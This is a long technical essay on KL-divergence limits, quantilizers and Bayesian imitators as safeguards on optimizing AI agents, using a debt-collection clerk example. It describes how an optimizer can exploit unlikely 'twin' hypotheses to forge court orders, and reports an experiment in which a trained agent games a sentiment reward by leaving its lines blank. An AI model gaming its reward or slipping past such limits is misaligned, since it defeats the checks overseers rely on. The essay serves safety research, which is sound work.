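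The person who replied admitted to having no great answer, but offered an intuition. People could have followed many plans that they didn't, usually because the plans never came to mind, not because they considered them and judged them bad. With a very good predictor, designers could therefore vary the starting conditions and collect the resulting actions. They could reorder a list of options, present it differently, or ask what someone would do if the room were slightly warmer or if certain random words had just come to mind. The person conceded that this can go wrong, since temperature is a bad thing to vary when the decision is whether to wear a jacket, but expected it to work in most cases, perhaps with a different method for each domain.

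A predictor can be nearly certain only if it is given nearly everything that influences the decision, so the dilemma is weaker than it looks. An imitator given only the customer's file has no information about which clerk is on duty, how the morning has gone or which case the clerk handled last. Even a perfect prediction from the file alone would spread probability over several letters, and all of that spread would reflect differences in what real clerks write. The problem returns as designers give the imitator more context to make it accurate.

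Varying the starting conditions handles that case correctly, since the person would take each of the resulting actions in circumstances close to the actual ones. But the designers' choice of variations now determines the base. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 starting conditions the clerk has just had a furious argument, and then sends an unlawful threat half the time. This adds 0.0005 to the expected harm, making the total about six times the careful clerk's 0.0001. If threats score well, a quantilizer will favour the conditions in which the clerk is angry, just as it favoured the ruthless collector.

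The method also needs a predictor that responds to the variations as the person would, and language models may not. The large swings that Angell and colleagues saw when they reworded requests probably reflect the models more than any human author. Designers can check variations that occur naturally in the records, such as the order in which files reached a clerk's desk, but not what a clerk would write after thinking of random words. No clerk in the records was ever in that position, so the imitator would have to rely on its prior.

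## How far can an optimizer go while staying close to a Bayesian imitator?

On the day the office changes its software, the imitator gives about a millionth of its weight to the clerk who would then turn to forgery. If the firm only draws letters from the imitator, he hardly matters. But the firm wants letters that score well, so it adds an optimizer and limits how far the optimizer may move from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues studied a limit called a KL budget, which caps the agent's total KL divergence from the imitator over its whole run. They proved that after an unprecedented event, an agent can get almost the highest possible score using an amount of KL divergence that barely depends on how long the run lasts.

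The budget limits KL(π‖ξ), the divergence from the agent π to the imitator ξ, which penalizes π for taking actions that are unlikely under ξ. If ξ were the clerks' own policy, any chance of π taking an action they would never take would make the divergence infinite. An open-minded imitator gives every such action a nonzero probability, so each one adds only a finite amount.

### Theorem 1

The agent writes a letter, its environment (the customer) replies or pays, and this continues for m turns. A scoring rule U_m then scores the whole history. The agent predicts customers with its own Solomonoff mixture, and a policy's value is the average score it would get if those predictions were right. V* is the highest value any policy can reach from the current turn. The KL divergence covers all the agent's remaining letters, under the replies that make it largest.

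An event E is any set of histories that a program can recognise, and K(E) is the length of the shortest such program.

Theorem 1 asserts that there is a constant d such that the following holds for every scoring rule, every event E and every target v below V*. If E happens for the first time at turn t, some policy π has a value above v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U_m) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x))] / log 2,

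where x is the history so far and ξ(x) is the probability that the mixture gave to it. In words, once something new and describable has happened, an agent can pursue its score almost as hard as an unrestricted maximizer. The price is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe the event, the scoring rule and the target.

With invented lengths, the terms for the overdue invoices might be:

| Term | What it describes | Bits |
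|---|---|---|
| K(E) | The office has changed its software | 15 |
| K(U_m) | The share of invoices paid within a month, over m letters | 60 |
| K(v·ξ(x)) | The score at which the search for a better plan may stop | 15 |
| d | General machinery, such as the search itself and the instruction to switch | 30 |
| **Total** | | **120** |

The number of remaining letters enters only through U_m, where it adds the few bits needed to write the number down. 120 bits is 0.012 bits per letter if 10,000 letters remain, and 0.00012 if a million remain.

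### How the proof works

For each hypothesis ν about the clerks, the proof constructs a twin, like the clerk who turns to forgery. The twin's program runs s, the program that computes ν, until E happens. After that, it ignores s and follows a policy π* that it finds by searching for high scores.

The program estimates a policy's value multiplied by ξ(x), starting from below and only raising the estimate as it computes for longer. It can't approximate the value itself this way, because that involves dividing by ξ(x), which it also knows only approximately. The target is therefore multiplied by ξ(x) too, and the search stops when it finds a policy whose estimate passes this target. If the target were higher than any policy can reach, the search would run forever, so the theorem requires v to be below V*.

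The twin's program contains s, a test for E, the scoring rule, the target and instructions that join them. It is therefore at most D bits longer than s, where D is the total length of the four parts added to s (120 bits in the example). So the twin starts with at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original.

A hypothesis and its twin make the same predictions until E happens, so the twin still has at least 2^(−D) times the hypothesis's weight when E first occurs. This holds for every hypothesis, including the one that describes the clerks correctly. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to one, so the twins together have at least 2^(−D) of the total.

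From then on, all the twins follow the same policy π*. For any sequence of letters a, the twins' part of the imitator's average is already enough to give

ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−D) · π*(a).

Every sequence of letters is at most 2^D times as likely under π* as under the imitator. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is therefore at most D for every sequence, so its average under π*, which is the KL divergence in bits, is also at most D.

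The formula in the 2024 preprint divides D by log 2. If the logarithms are in base 2, log 2 is 1 and the formula matches the proof. In nats, the proof gives D multiplied by 0.69, while the formula gives D divided by 0.69. For the 120 bits in the example, the proof gives 83 nats and the formula gives 173. The theorem is true in either unit, but in nats its bound is about twice the one the proof gives.

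### Why more letters from the clerks hardly help

Of the bound's four terms, only the target term depends on the size of the record, and only weakly. If the record contains a million bits of information, ξ(x) is around 2^(−1,000,000). That number has a short description, because its exponent takes only about 20 bits to write and its leading digits take a few more. A record with a thousand times as much information would add about ten bits to the description. By this estimate, the bound grows at most logarithmically with the amount of data.

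A longer record also leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but they run out very slowly. In Proposition 2, Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than every computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the passing of time as the event. The ten-thousandth letter is unprecedented when the agent writes it, and "turn 10,000" has a short description. Turns 100,000 and 1,000,000 come later, and describing each requires only its number of zeros. The same argument works for any computable function f that rises towards infinity, however slowly. Let milestone n be the first turn at which f reaches n. Between milestones n and n + 1, the next milestone can be described by a program for f and the bits needed to write n + 1. For large enough n, that takes fewer than n bits, so the simplest event still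 to come has a description shorter than the current value of f.

The proposition doesn't guarantee that the event comes soon. After turn 1,000,000, the next power of ten is nine million turns away, and the run may end before then. But the next power of two always arrives by the time the number of turns has doubled. After turn 1,000,000, it is turn 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the exponent 20 takes about five bits to write. The agent doesn't need to wait, because the present turn is always unprecedented, although writing its exact number can take about 20 bits around turn 1,000,000.

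Nothing about debt collection changes at letter 1,048,576, so a real clerk would write the same letter as the day before. The theorem only requires the event to mark when the twins depart from the clerks. An agent with no urgent task can therefore imitate the clerks exactly until an event with a short description occurs. The KL divergence of a run is the divergence up to any turn plus the expected divergence after it, so exact imitation adds none, and the agent can still use its whole KL allowance when it switches.

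### Why total variation distance is a worse limit

Cohen and colleagues use an exchange argument to prove their Theorem 2, that a limit on total variation distance lets only score-maximizing actions become more likely. Suppose the best policy within the limit makes some action more likely than the base does, although another action has a higher value. Then the policy also makes some run that begins with the worse action more likely than the base does. Moving a small probability ε away from that run lowers the distance by ε, and adding it to a run in which every action is optimal raises the distance by at most ε. The new policy is still within the limit and has a higher score, so the original policy can't have been the best.

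The 0.1-quantilizer for the careful clerk is at a distance of about 0.85 from him, mostly because it offers instalments much more often than he does, and it forges a court order once in 1,000 letters. An agent limited to a distance of 0.01 forges about once in 100, even though its limit looks far stricter. KL divergence penalizes rare letters more heavily, but when the base is a Bayesian imitator, the twins limit that penalty.

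### Carrying the result over to quantilizers

Theorem 1 is about KL budgets, but its proof also applies to quantilizers. The derivation here extends Cohen and colleagues' result.

The quantilizer could choose once, among complete plans that each specify what to write after every possible sequence of replies. It would draw a plan from the imitator by picking a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and following that hypothesis to the end of the run. When E has just happened, the draw produces a twin with probability at least 2^(−D), and the plan is then π*.

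If q is at most 2^(−D), the quantilizer's cap of 1/q therefore lets it choose π* every time. A quantilizer has the highest average score of any rule that obeys its cap, so it scores at least as well as π*, whose score can be as close to the maximum as the target requires. In the example, q would have to be 2^(−120), or about one in 10³⁶, which no firm would choose. A q of one in a million was enough for the much simpler clerk who switches to forgery.

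Above that value of q, a quantilizer is much safer than an agent with a KL budget of log2(1/q) bits. An agent whose budget b is smaller than D can flip a weighted coin once, when E happens. With probability p it follows π* for the rest of the run, and otherwise it imitates the clerks. Its divergence is at most p·D bits, so it can set p = b/D. A quantilizer can't do this, because its cap applies to each plan separately, not to an average, so it can raise the chance of a twin from 2^(−D) to at most 2^(−D)/q.

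The table compares the two when each has 20 bits, assuming that the twins' weight is exactly 2^(−D) and that no other hypothesis leads to π*.

| Extra length of the twins, D | Chance of following π* with a KL budget of 20 bits | Largest chance with a quantilizer at q = 2^(−20) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 40 bits | about 1/2 | about 1 in a million |
| 120 bits | about 1/6 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
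| 1,000 bits | about 1/50 | about 1 in 10²⁹⁵ |

Designers who don't know D can therefore rely on a quantilizer much more than on a KL budget. If D is 40 bits, the quantilizer is still safe from the twins, but the agent with the KL budget abandons the clerks' behaviour in half its runs.

### A limit on each letter or on the whole run

This advantage depends on applying the cap to the whole run. A quantilizer that chooses afresh for each letter, with q = 0.1, can make each letter up to ten times as likely as under the imitator, which is 3.3 bits per letter. The total is 19.9 bits after six letters. After seven, a sequence of letters can be ten million times as likely as under the imitator, while the forger's 20 bits require a factor of only about one million. A plan that requires 120 bits comes within reach at the 37th letter.

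Whether such a quantilizer uses all these bits depends on whether the plan's surprises come all at once or gradually. The forger's first letter after the change is a 20-bit surprise, so a cap of ten raises its chance only from one in a million to about one in 100,000. If the first letter is honest instead, it refutes the hypothesis that he forges an order for every customer, and the quantilizer cannot amplify that hypothesis later. But a clerk whose letters become slightly firmer every week can pass the filter again and again, because each letter is only about ten times less likely than an ordinary one, and each one raises the imitator's probability that the clerk writes this way.

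The cap is weaker when it applies to shorter steps. Language models write text in fragments of about a word, and a designer could apply the cap to each fragment. At 3.3 bits per word, a 300-word letter would have an allowance of about 1,000 bits, enough for almost any plan whose surprises are spread thinly enough across the words.

A limit on total divergence over the whole run closes this gap, but it leaves little room for useful optimization. Suppose the firm allows 20 bits for 10,000 letters, or 0.002 bits per letter. If the agent spreads the bits evenly, it can raise the careful clerk's average proxy score only from 0.38 to about 0.39. If it uses all 20 bits to follow the forger when the software changes, it scores 0.95 on every letter. An agent that maximizes its score within the limit will therefore follow the forger. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider total divergence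 rather than divergence per fragment. Here, 0.002 bits per letter would look reassuring whichever way the agent used the bits.

### Quantilizers and short plans

An earlier critic of quantilizers reached a similar conclusion by another route, arguing online that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose plans can be at most log₂(1/q) bits long, up to a constant number of bits. At q = 1/1,000, that limit is about ten bits. The critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had mostly found this unsatisfactory.

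Suppose the base favours plans with short descriptions, so that a plan of n bits has probability about 2^(−n). A quantilizer with q a little below that probability must then do at least as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, an optimizer that may output only n bits, plus a constant, can have a plan from the top 2^(−n) of the base carried out. A pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of plans sampled from the base. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2^(−n), so the number of the first such plan has roughly n bits, and the optimizer can output that number.

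The half about short plans is the one that matters for safety, and it fails for a careful human base. "Forge an order for every customer" is a short plan, but a clerk who would never do it gives it zero probability. This half does hold for a Bayesian imitator after an unprecedented event, because Theorem 1 shows that the imitator then gives every short plan at least a minimum probability that depends on the plan's length. The other half holds for any base a program can sample from, but it is less worrying because choosing the best of 2ⁿ numbered plans is the same as best-of-N sampling and keeps the same kind of cap on harm.

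### Objections to the theorem

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so Cohen and colleagues define the limit on the agent in terms of computable approximations to the imitator. As both the approximation and the optimizer improve, the limit becomes weak when unprecedented events occur. This result is asymptotic and gives no rate at which real systems would approach it. A twin's search through possible policies is also an enormous calculation, and an imitator with limited computing power can predict a maximizer only as well as it can work out what the maximizer would do. That protects designers when the best plan is hard to find, but much less in the invoice example, where anyone can see that a forged court order would bring in money.

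The theorem gives no value for the constant d, which depends on the programming language that defines description length. The designers could choose a language in which optimizing programs are long, but once the language is fixed, d stays the same as the data grow. The scoring rule may be a bigger obstacle. The table's 60 bits would suit a simple rule about payments, but developers of language models often use a neural network with billions of parameters as the score. If no short program computes nearly the same scores, K(U_m) could be millions of bits and the bound would be too loose to be useful. Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats (about 14 and 29 bits) in their experiment, and even a well-written scoring rule could take more bits than that to describe.

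However, the bound is only an upper limit on the number of bits needed. A simple policy may score very well without being defined by its score, as the forger does. Describing him requires no scoring rule, target or search, so he takes 20 bits in the example where the general-purpose maximizer takes 120. Cohen and colleagues' experiment supports this distinction. Their agent settled on behaviour that was simple and probably close to optimal, but they acknowledge that its optimality wasn't what made it simple, so the experiment didn't confirm that part of the theory.

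Another objection is that the theorem proves only that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, and training might never find it. Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by defining an optimizer whose value approaches the best available within its budget as its computation grows. If some permitted policy scores above v, the optimizer will also score above v with enough computation, though it may find a different policy. In the invoice example, the best lawful letter scores 0.70 and a forged order scores 0.95, so any policy that averages 0.94 must forge an order for at least 96 percent of customers.

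On LessWrong, one reader of the paper doubted that imitation has a special weakness in new situations, because designers who can extrapolate from past rewards can probably extrapolate normal behaviour as well. The reply was that rewards generalize further. For example, someone might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would take. The theorem suggests another difference. Hypotheses about rewards have twins too, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a twin with a millionth of the weight can change an agent's estimate of average reward by at most about a millionth. With imitation, a KL budget of 20 bits lets the agent act all the time on an equally unlikely hypothesis about the clerks.

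Another reader of Cohen and colleagues compared the failure to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Methods that combine information at several scales have helped there, so the reader suggested penalizing text that looks abnormal in summary as well as fragment by fragment. If the text is compared with the imitator's, this adds nothing to a budget for the whole run, because summarizing discards information and the summaries can't diverge more than the letters do. Comparing it with the clerks' real records could help, because a month in which every customer receives a court order is unlike any month on file. The reader noted that a penalty relative to the true human policy should do this automatically, but nobody can compute one.

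Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to fail exactly as the theorem describes. Their claim is about advanced agents, which would search more thoroughly and start from more open-minded imitators. They trained an agent with a fixed KL budget on top of Mixtral, an open language model, to test whether ordinary training already finds departures from human behaviour that use little KL.

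## Do real language models show this weakness?

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained agent wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral's base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

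Mixtral was also the agent's base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. Developers more often apply a fixed KL penalty per token. Cohen and colleagues tried that first and couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built the limit into the network. At each token, the agent chose how much of its remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that amount. The program then subtracted from the budget the log of the ratio of the chosen token's probability under the agent to its probability under Mixtral.

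This accounting follows what the agent wrote, so it works much like a quantilizer's cap on whole episodes, although a single token can exceed the limit. A quantilizer that kept the best 1 in 22,000 conversations could also make a conversation up to e¹⁰ times as likely, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test one.

### The silent teacher

With 20 nats, the agent learned to leave the teacher's lines blank. The student then left its lines blank too, and DistilBERT gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5.

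That is a good score because rewards add up over the episode and blank exchanges are short. For example, if a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a blank one takes 10 tokens and earns 0.5, an episode could fit six friendly exchanges worth 5.4 or 25 blank ones worth 12.5. The agent even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

The agent used most of the nats this behaviour required in the first few replies. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose Mixtral gives the first blank line a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 5, and every later one 9 in 10, because by then the transcript looks like one in which nobody speaks. The first line uses 6.9 nats, the second 1.6, and the other 23 together only 2.4, or about 11 in total. An agent with a limit of 20 nats can do this every time, but one with a limit of 10 can't quite. The real 10-nat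 agents used almost all their nats on the switch to silence and succeeded only some of the time.

Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller. They discarded one of the four because it learned to earn much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimized agent does, but ordinary training still failed to find the exploit in one run out of seven.

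They then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The model that had undergone less optimization won every comparison by a wide margin.

| Pair | Less optimized model judged better | Less optimized model judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

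The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The judge was a language model that is weak by current standards, but a case where the teacher says nothing is not hard to judge.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the divergence allowed per token, blank replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. With the invented probabilities above, going from 25 blank lines to 50 adds only 3 nats of divergence, for a total of about 14. An agent with 20 nats for 512 tokens has the same allowance per token as one with 10 nats for 256, yet it gives blank replies far more reliably.

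### Would real teachers do this?

The agent is supposed to stay close to the people whose text Mixtral learned from, so it matters how often real teachers behave this way. If the base produces a certain kind of conversation with probability p, the smallest KL divergence from the base that lets an agent always produce that kind is ln(1/p). A divergence of ten nats is therefore enough for an agent to always behave in a way that the base does once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations.

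Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text. Their explanation is that an imitator readily shows simple behaviour that its demonstrators never would.

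The inference has two weak points, and the first is arithmetical. The figure of 22,000 applies to an agent that is always silent, but the 10-nat agents sometimes spoke. If an agent were silent in half its episodes, and one in 22,000 real conversations were silent, that difference alone would account for only 4.3 nats. Silent conversations would have to be rarer than about one in 2 billion to account for all 10 nats.

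The second is that Mixtral predicts documents, and worksheets, blank forms and damaged chat logs can all contain a speaker's label with nothing after it. Nobody outside Mixtral's developer can count these in the training data, but they may well be more common than silent teachers. If so, Mixtral could be quite accurate about documents, and the agent would have found a kind of document with no teacher in it, much as selection for quick payment found the ruthless collector. The result would be just as bad for the student, but the cause would be different. Text from real teachers would largely remove blank forms from the base, but no amount of it would remove the theorem's twins.

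Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the link between high scores and simplicity remains unconfirmed. The experiment also did not include an unprecedented event, since a teacher talking to a student is a familiar situation. It does support the middle of the argument, that a predictor can give simple, unwanted behaviour enough probability that an optimizer will find it.

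The result also depends on a flawed reward. If the agent had received the average score per reply, silence would have earned 0.5 and a pleasant conversation would have earned more. But KL limits are meant to contain the effects of flawed rewards, so this is a fair test of them.

No independent replication seems to have appeared. On LessWrong, one reader of Cohen and colleagues' work made the broader objection that keeping an AI close to a demonstrator works only until someone wants it to do what the demonstrator couldn't. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit could hold back superhuman ability.

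### Do models predict as a Bayesian would?

The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, so its relevance depends partly on whether trained networks behave like one. Most research on this concerns in-context prediction, meaning how a model's predictions change with the text in its prompt.

If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from some family, and a network learns to predict the next item, the lowest possible average loss belongs to the Bayesian predictor that starts from the true family and updates on the sequence so far. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates this result and its conditions. The family must be well defined, the order of the examples must carry no information, and the network must be flexible enough to approximate the ideal predictor. Fan notes that real models do respond to the order of examples, and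 treats this as a deviation from the ideal.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences and compared their predictions with the ideal Bayesian ones, which could be calculated exactly. In the simplest case, each sequence recorded flips of a biased coin. One network trained only on coins that land heads 20 or 80 percent of the time, and another on coins of every bias. On coins from the first group, the first network saved 2.293 bits over 256 predictions compared with the second. The ideal predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

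The match also held outside the training conditions. Feder and Urbanke trained a network on symbols that each combined two independent patterns, then scrambled the symbols so that the patterns were no longer independent. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all assume independence can never learn that the patterns depend on each other. After 1,024 symbols, it was still losing 2.299 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knew the source, and the network was losing 2.309.

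The test closest to an unprecedented event looked at what networks predicted after a symbol that had just appeared for the first time in a sequence. In one family of sources, other symbols gave clues about what usually followed the new one, and the networks used them. In another family, there were no such clues, and the networks guessed almost uniformly. The ideal predictor did the same in both cases.

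These results support the view that a trained network falls back on something like a prior in new situations, but they don't show that the prior is broad. The scrambled-symbol result suggests it is narrow, since the network kept making the same mistake because its training had never included the truth. Theorem 1 requires an imitator that gives some weight to every describable way the clerks might behave, and a network can do excellent Bayesian inference over a much narrower set.

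Feder and Urbanke also note limits to their results. The networks had at most 26 million parameters, and the sources used at most 64 symbols. Small networks missed structure that larger ones with more training found. A matching loss doesn't prove that a network computes probabilities as a Bayesian would. And if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, as web text may not be, there is no ideal predictor for the network to imitate.

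### Pretrained models and coin flips

Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for natural text. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that studies of language tasks therefore can't distinguish real Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorized templates. One way around this is to test pretrained language models on a task simple enough that the ideal prediction can be calculated exactly.

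In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, to predict coin flips. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Telling base models that a coin was unfair made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent. Showing them three actual flips improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not remove the error completely. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update roughly as a Bayesian would and that most of their errors come from poor starting assumptions.

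The fit was closest when the Bayesian formula gave older flips less weight. This matters for a model that imitates clerks. Suppose a model starts with even odds on whether a letter is forged and reduces the weight of everything it has seen by 5 percent with each new letter. After 100 honest letters, it gives a forgery a probability of about 1 in 3,400, while the ordinary Bayesian formula, which weights all letters equally, gives 1 in 102. After one forged letter, the discounting model's probability jumps to 5 percent and the ordinary formula's rises only to 2 percent. Such a model gives a break in the pattern very little probability until one happens, and then quickly shifts toward the new pattern. An agent that can break the pattern itself could exploit this. The quick shift may also be part of the reason why a few blank lines were enough to make silence likely.

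Discounting older evidence can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. A predictor should give recent evidence more weight if its source may change from time to time, and documents do change subject and speaker.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used a test that needs no correct answer. A Bayesian's present forecast equals the average of its future forecasts, because it already includes any foreseeable change. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If an imitator gives a 2 percent chance of a legal threat in its first letter, and then treats its own letters as evidence, the chance for its fiftieth letter should also average 2 percent over many runs. Kim and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues (2024) found violations of this property in artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

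Kim and colleagues tested a more ordinary task, in which an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift. They point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. If a firm draws a long run of letters from one model, the rate of threats measured on first letters may differ from the rate in later ones because of this early drift.

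These findings conflict on the effect of scale. Feder and Urbanke's larger networks came closer to the ideal Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues compared models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that size made little difference, with the largest often slightly worse at learning from examples. Cohen and colleagues worry that better predictors will resemble the ideal Bayesian more. The pretrained models tested so far provide little support for that, but all of them are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

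None of this evidence tests the theorem directly, either. A language model learns most of what it knows about clerks in training and stores it in its weights. Experiments with coin flips in a prompt show how a model combines that knowledge with a few hundred words of new evidence, but not how much probability training leaves for behaviour that no demonstrator showed. A direct test would train a model on people who never do a certain thing, change some circumstance, and measure the probability the model then gives to that behaviour.

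### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

Work on control tasks, in which an agent chooses continuous actions such as the angle of a joint, found the opposite fault. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) addresses the problem that an imitator fitted by maximum likelihood becomes overconfident in situations far from its data. Maximum likelihood chooses the single model that makes the demonstrations most probable, with no averaging over alternatives.

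Overconfidence undermines a KL limit because even small departures from an overconfident imitator produce a very large KL divergence. Suppose an imitator predicts an angle with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1 degree. An agent that uses the same curve, shifted by 1 degree, has a KL divergence of half a nat. If the imitator's standard deviation shrinks to 0.01 degrees in an unfamiliar position, and the agent matches it, the same shift produces a divergence of 5,000 nats. A penalty of that size outweighs the reward. A hard limit or quantilization would force the agent to copy the imitator's guess, even though no demonstrations support it.

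Later work dealt with this in different ways. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) builds on cloned policies and contrasts its approach with cloning by Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty increases with distance from the data. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves guarantees for agents that stay close to a cloned policy, but assumes that policies give every action at least some minimum probability, because otherwise the KL divergence could be unbounded.

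Such a floor can keep the limit from being so tight that it enforces a bad guess, but it also limits the penalty for actions that no demonstrator would take. If every action has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, any single action uses at most 6.9 nats of the agent's limit. Language models give every token some probability, so they have a built-in floor, but it can be extremely low.

### Rare, enormous rewards

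An agent can also exploit a reward at low KL divergence from the base even when the base has no flaws. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a proxy reward equals true value plus an error, the outcome depends on how often the error is extreme.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the base's chance of a reward above t is 1/t², so it produces a reward of 1,000 about once in a million tries. An agent that does so once in 1,000 tries raises its average reward by about 1, and its KL divergence from the base is about 0.006 nats. Getting a reward of a million once in a million tries raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. By choosing ever rarer and larger rewards, the agent can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while its true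 value stays about the same as the base's.

The plan doesn't work when the reward has a lighter tail. If the chance of a reward above t falls as e^(−t), either version of the plan requires a divergence of about 1 nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small divergence then allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

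Similar results have been proved for a rule that takes random outputs above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected outputs back to the base's. The selected outputs are then mostly the ones the proxy overrates most. This is harmless on average in the model used for the proof, because error and value are unrelated. It is worse when the outputs the proxy overrates do damage, as a forged court order does.

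Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, which score outputs during training on human feedback. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A chat model that produced the best of these 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

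Cohen and colleagues' agents obtained permanent silence while departing from the base by a similar amount. The two exploits differ in how probable they are under the base. The text that Kwa and colleagues' search found had a probability of about e^(−1,340), or roughly 10 nats for each of its 133 tokens, which makes it close to random noise. Silence is far more probable because, after the first blank line, further blank lines are no longer unlikely.

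The comparison also shows that bounding the reward doesn't prevent all exploitation. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards, which rule out the heavy-tailed exploit, but the agents still exploited DistilBERT's scores, which never exceeded 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that departures like these, which add little KL divergence, help to explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton earlier found that true reward first rises and then falls as a model moves away from its base.

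### Training practice since 2024

Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learning agents whose training penalizes divergence from a purely predictive base. That sentence appears in both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference version.

Not all training methods that limit KL divergence limit it from a fixed model. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, traces the history of these methods. Trust region policy optimization (2015) keeps each update close to the previous version of the model, and proximal policy optimization (2017) does much the same by simpler means. This prevents sudden jumps, but thousands of small updates can still take the model very far from where it began. Group-relative policy optimization (2024) adds a penalty for divergence from a fixed reference model, which is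 the kind of limit the theorem concerns.

In September 2026, research papers still commonly used a penalty for divergence from a reference model. Fan calls it the standard objective for training on human preferences and on answers that a program can check, but notes that many practical algorithms only approximate it. The reference need not be a pure predictor, however. If developers use a model that has already had reinforcement learning as the reference for the next round, the penalty keeps the new model close to the results of earlier optimization, and the argument about human demonstrators no longer applies directly.

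These works don't show what the leading laboratories do with their newest models, so Cohen and colleagues' sentence is safest read as a description of 2024. If a laboratory has since dropped the penalty, the theorem would not apply to it, but only because it gave up the safeguard that the theorem is about.

Even where the penalty remains, it may do little to restrain long-term plans. One commenter on the forum post thinks that it works mostly from sentence to sentence, and that it keeps a model from writing gibberish but still lets it exploit its reward through long, well-written paragraphs that lead naturally to the exploit.

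## Does a pessimistic imitator restore the guarantee?

A Bayesian imitator fails as a base because it averages its hypotheses' predictions, so an optimizer can seek out an action that only one unlikely hypothesis predicts. If the imitator instead gave each action the lowest probability that any of its hypotheses assigns, an unlikely hypothesis could only lower an action's probability.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built an imitator on this rule and proved several guarantees for it. The idea came from reinforcement learning, where Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an agent that maximizes the reward it expects in the worst of a set of plausible worlds. The imitator applies the same pessimism to its predictions about a person.

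### Taking the minimum

The imitator has a setting α between 0 and 1. Before each action, it goes through four steps:

1. It calculates the posterior weight of every hypothesis about the demonstrator. Only actions that the demonstrator took count as evidence, so the imitator can't mistake its own habits for the demonstrator's.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
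3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
4. It draws an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose an imitator with α = 0.2 has three hypotheses about a clerk, with these invented numbers.

| | Weight | Polite reminder | Offer of instalments | Forged court order | Ask |
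|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clerk | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Occasional forger | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Habitual forger | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
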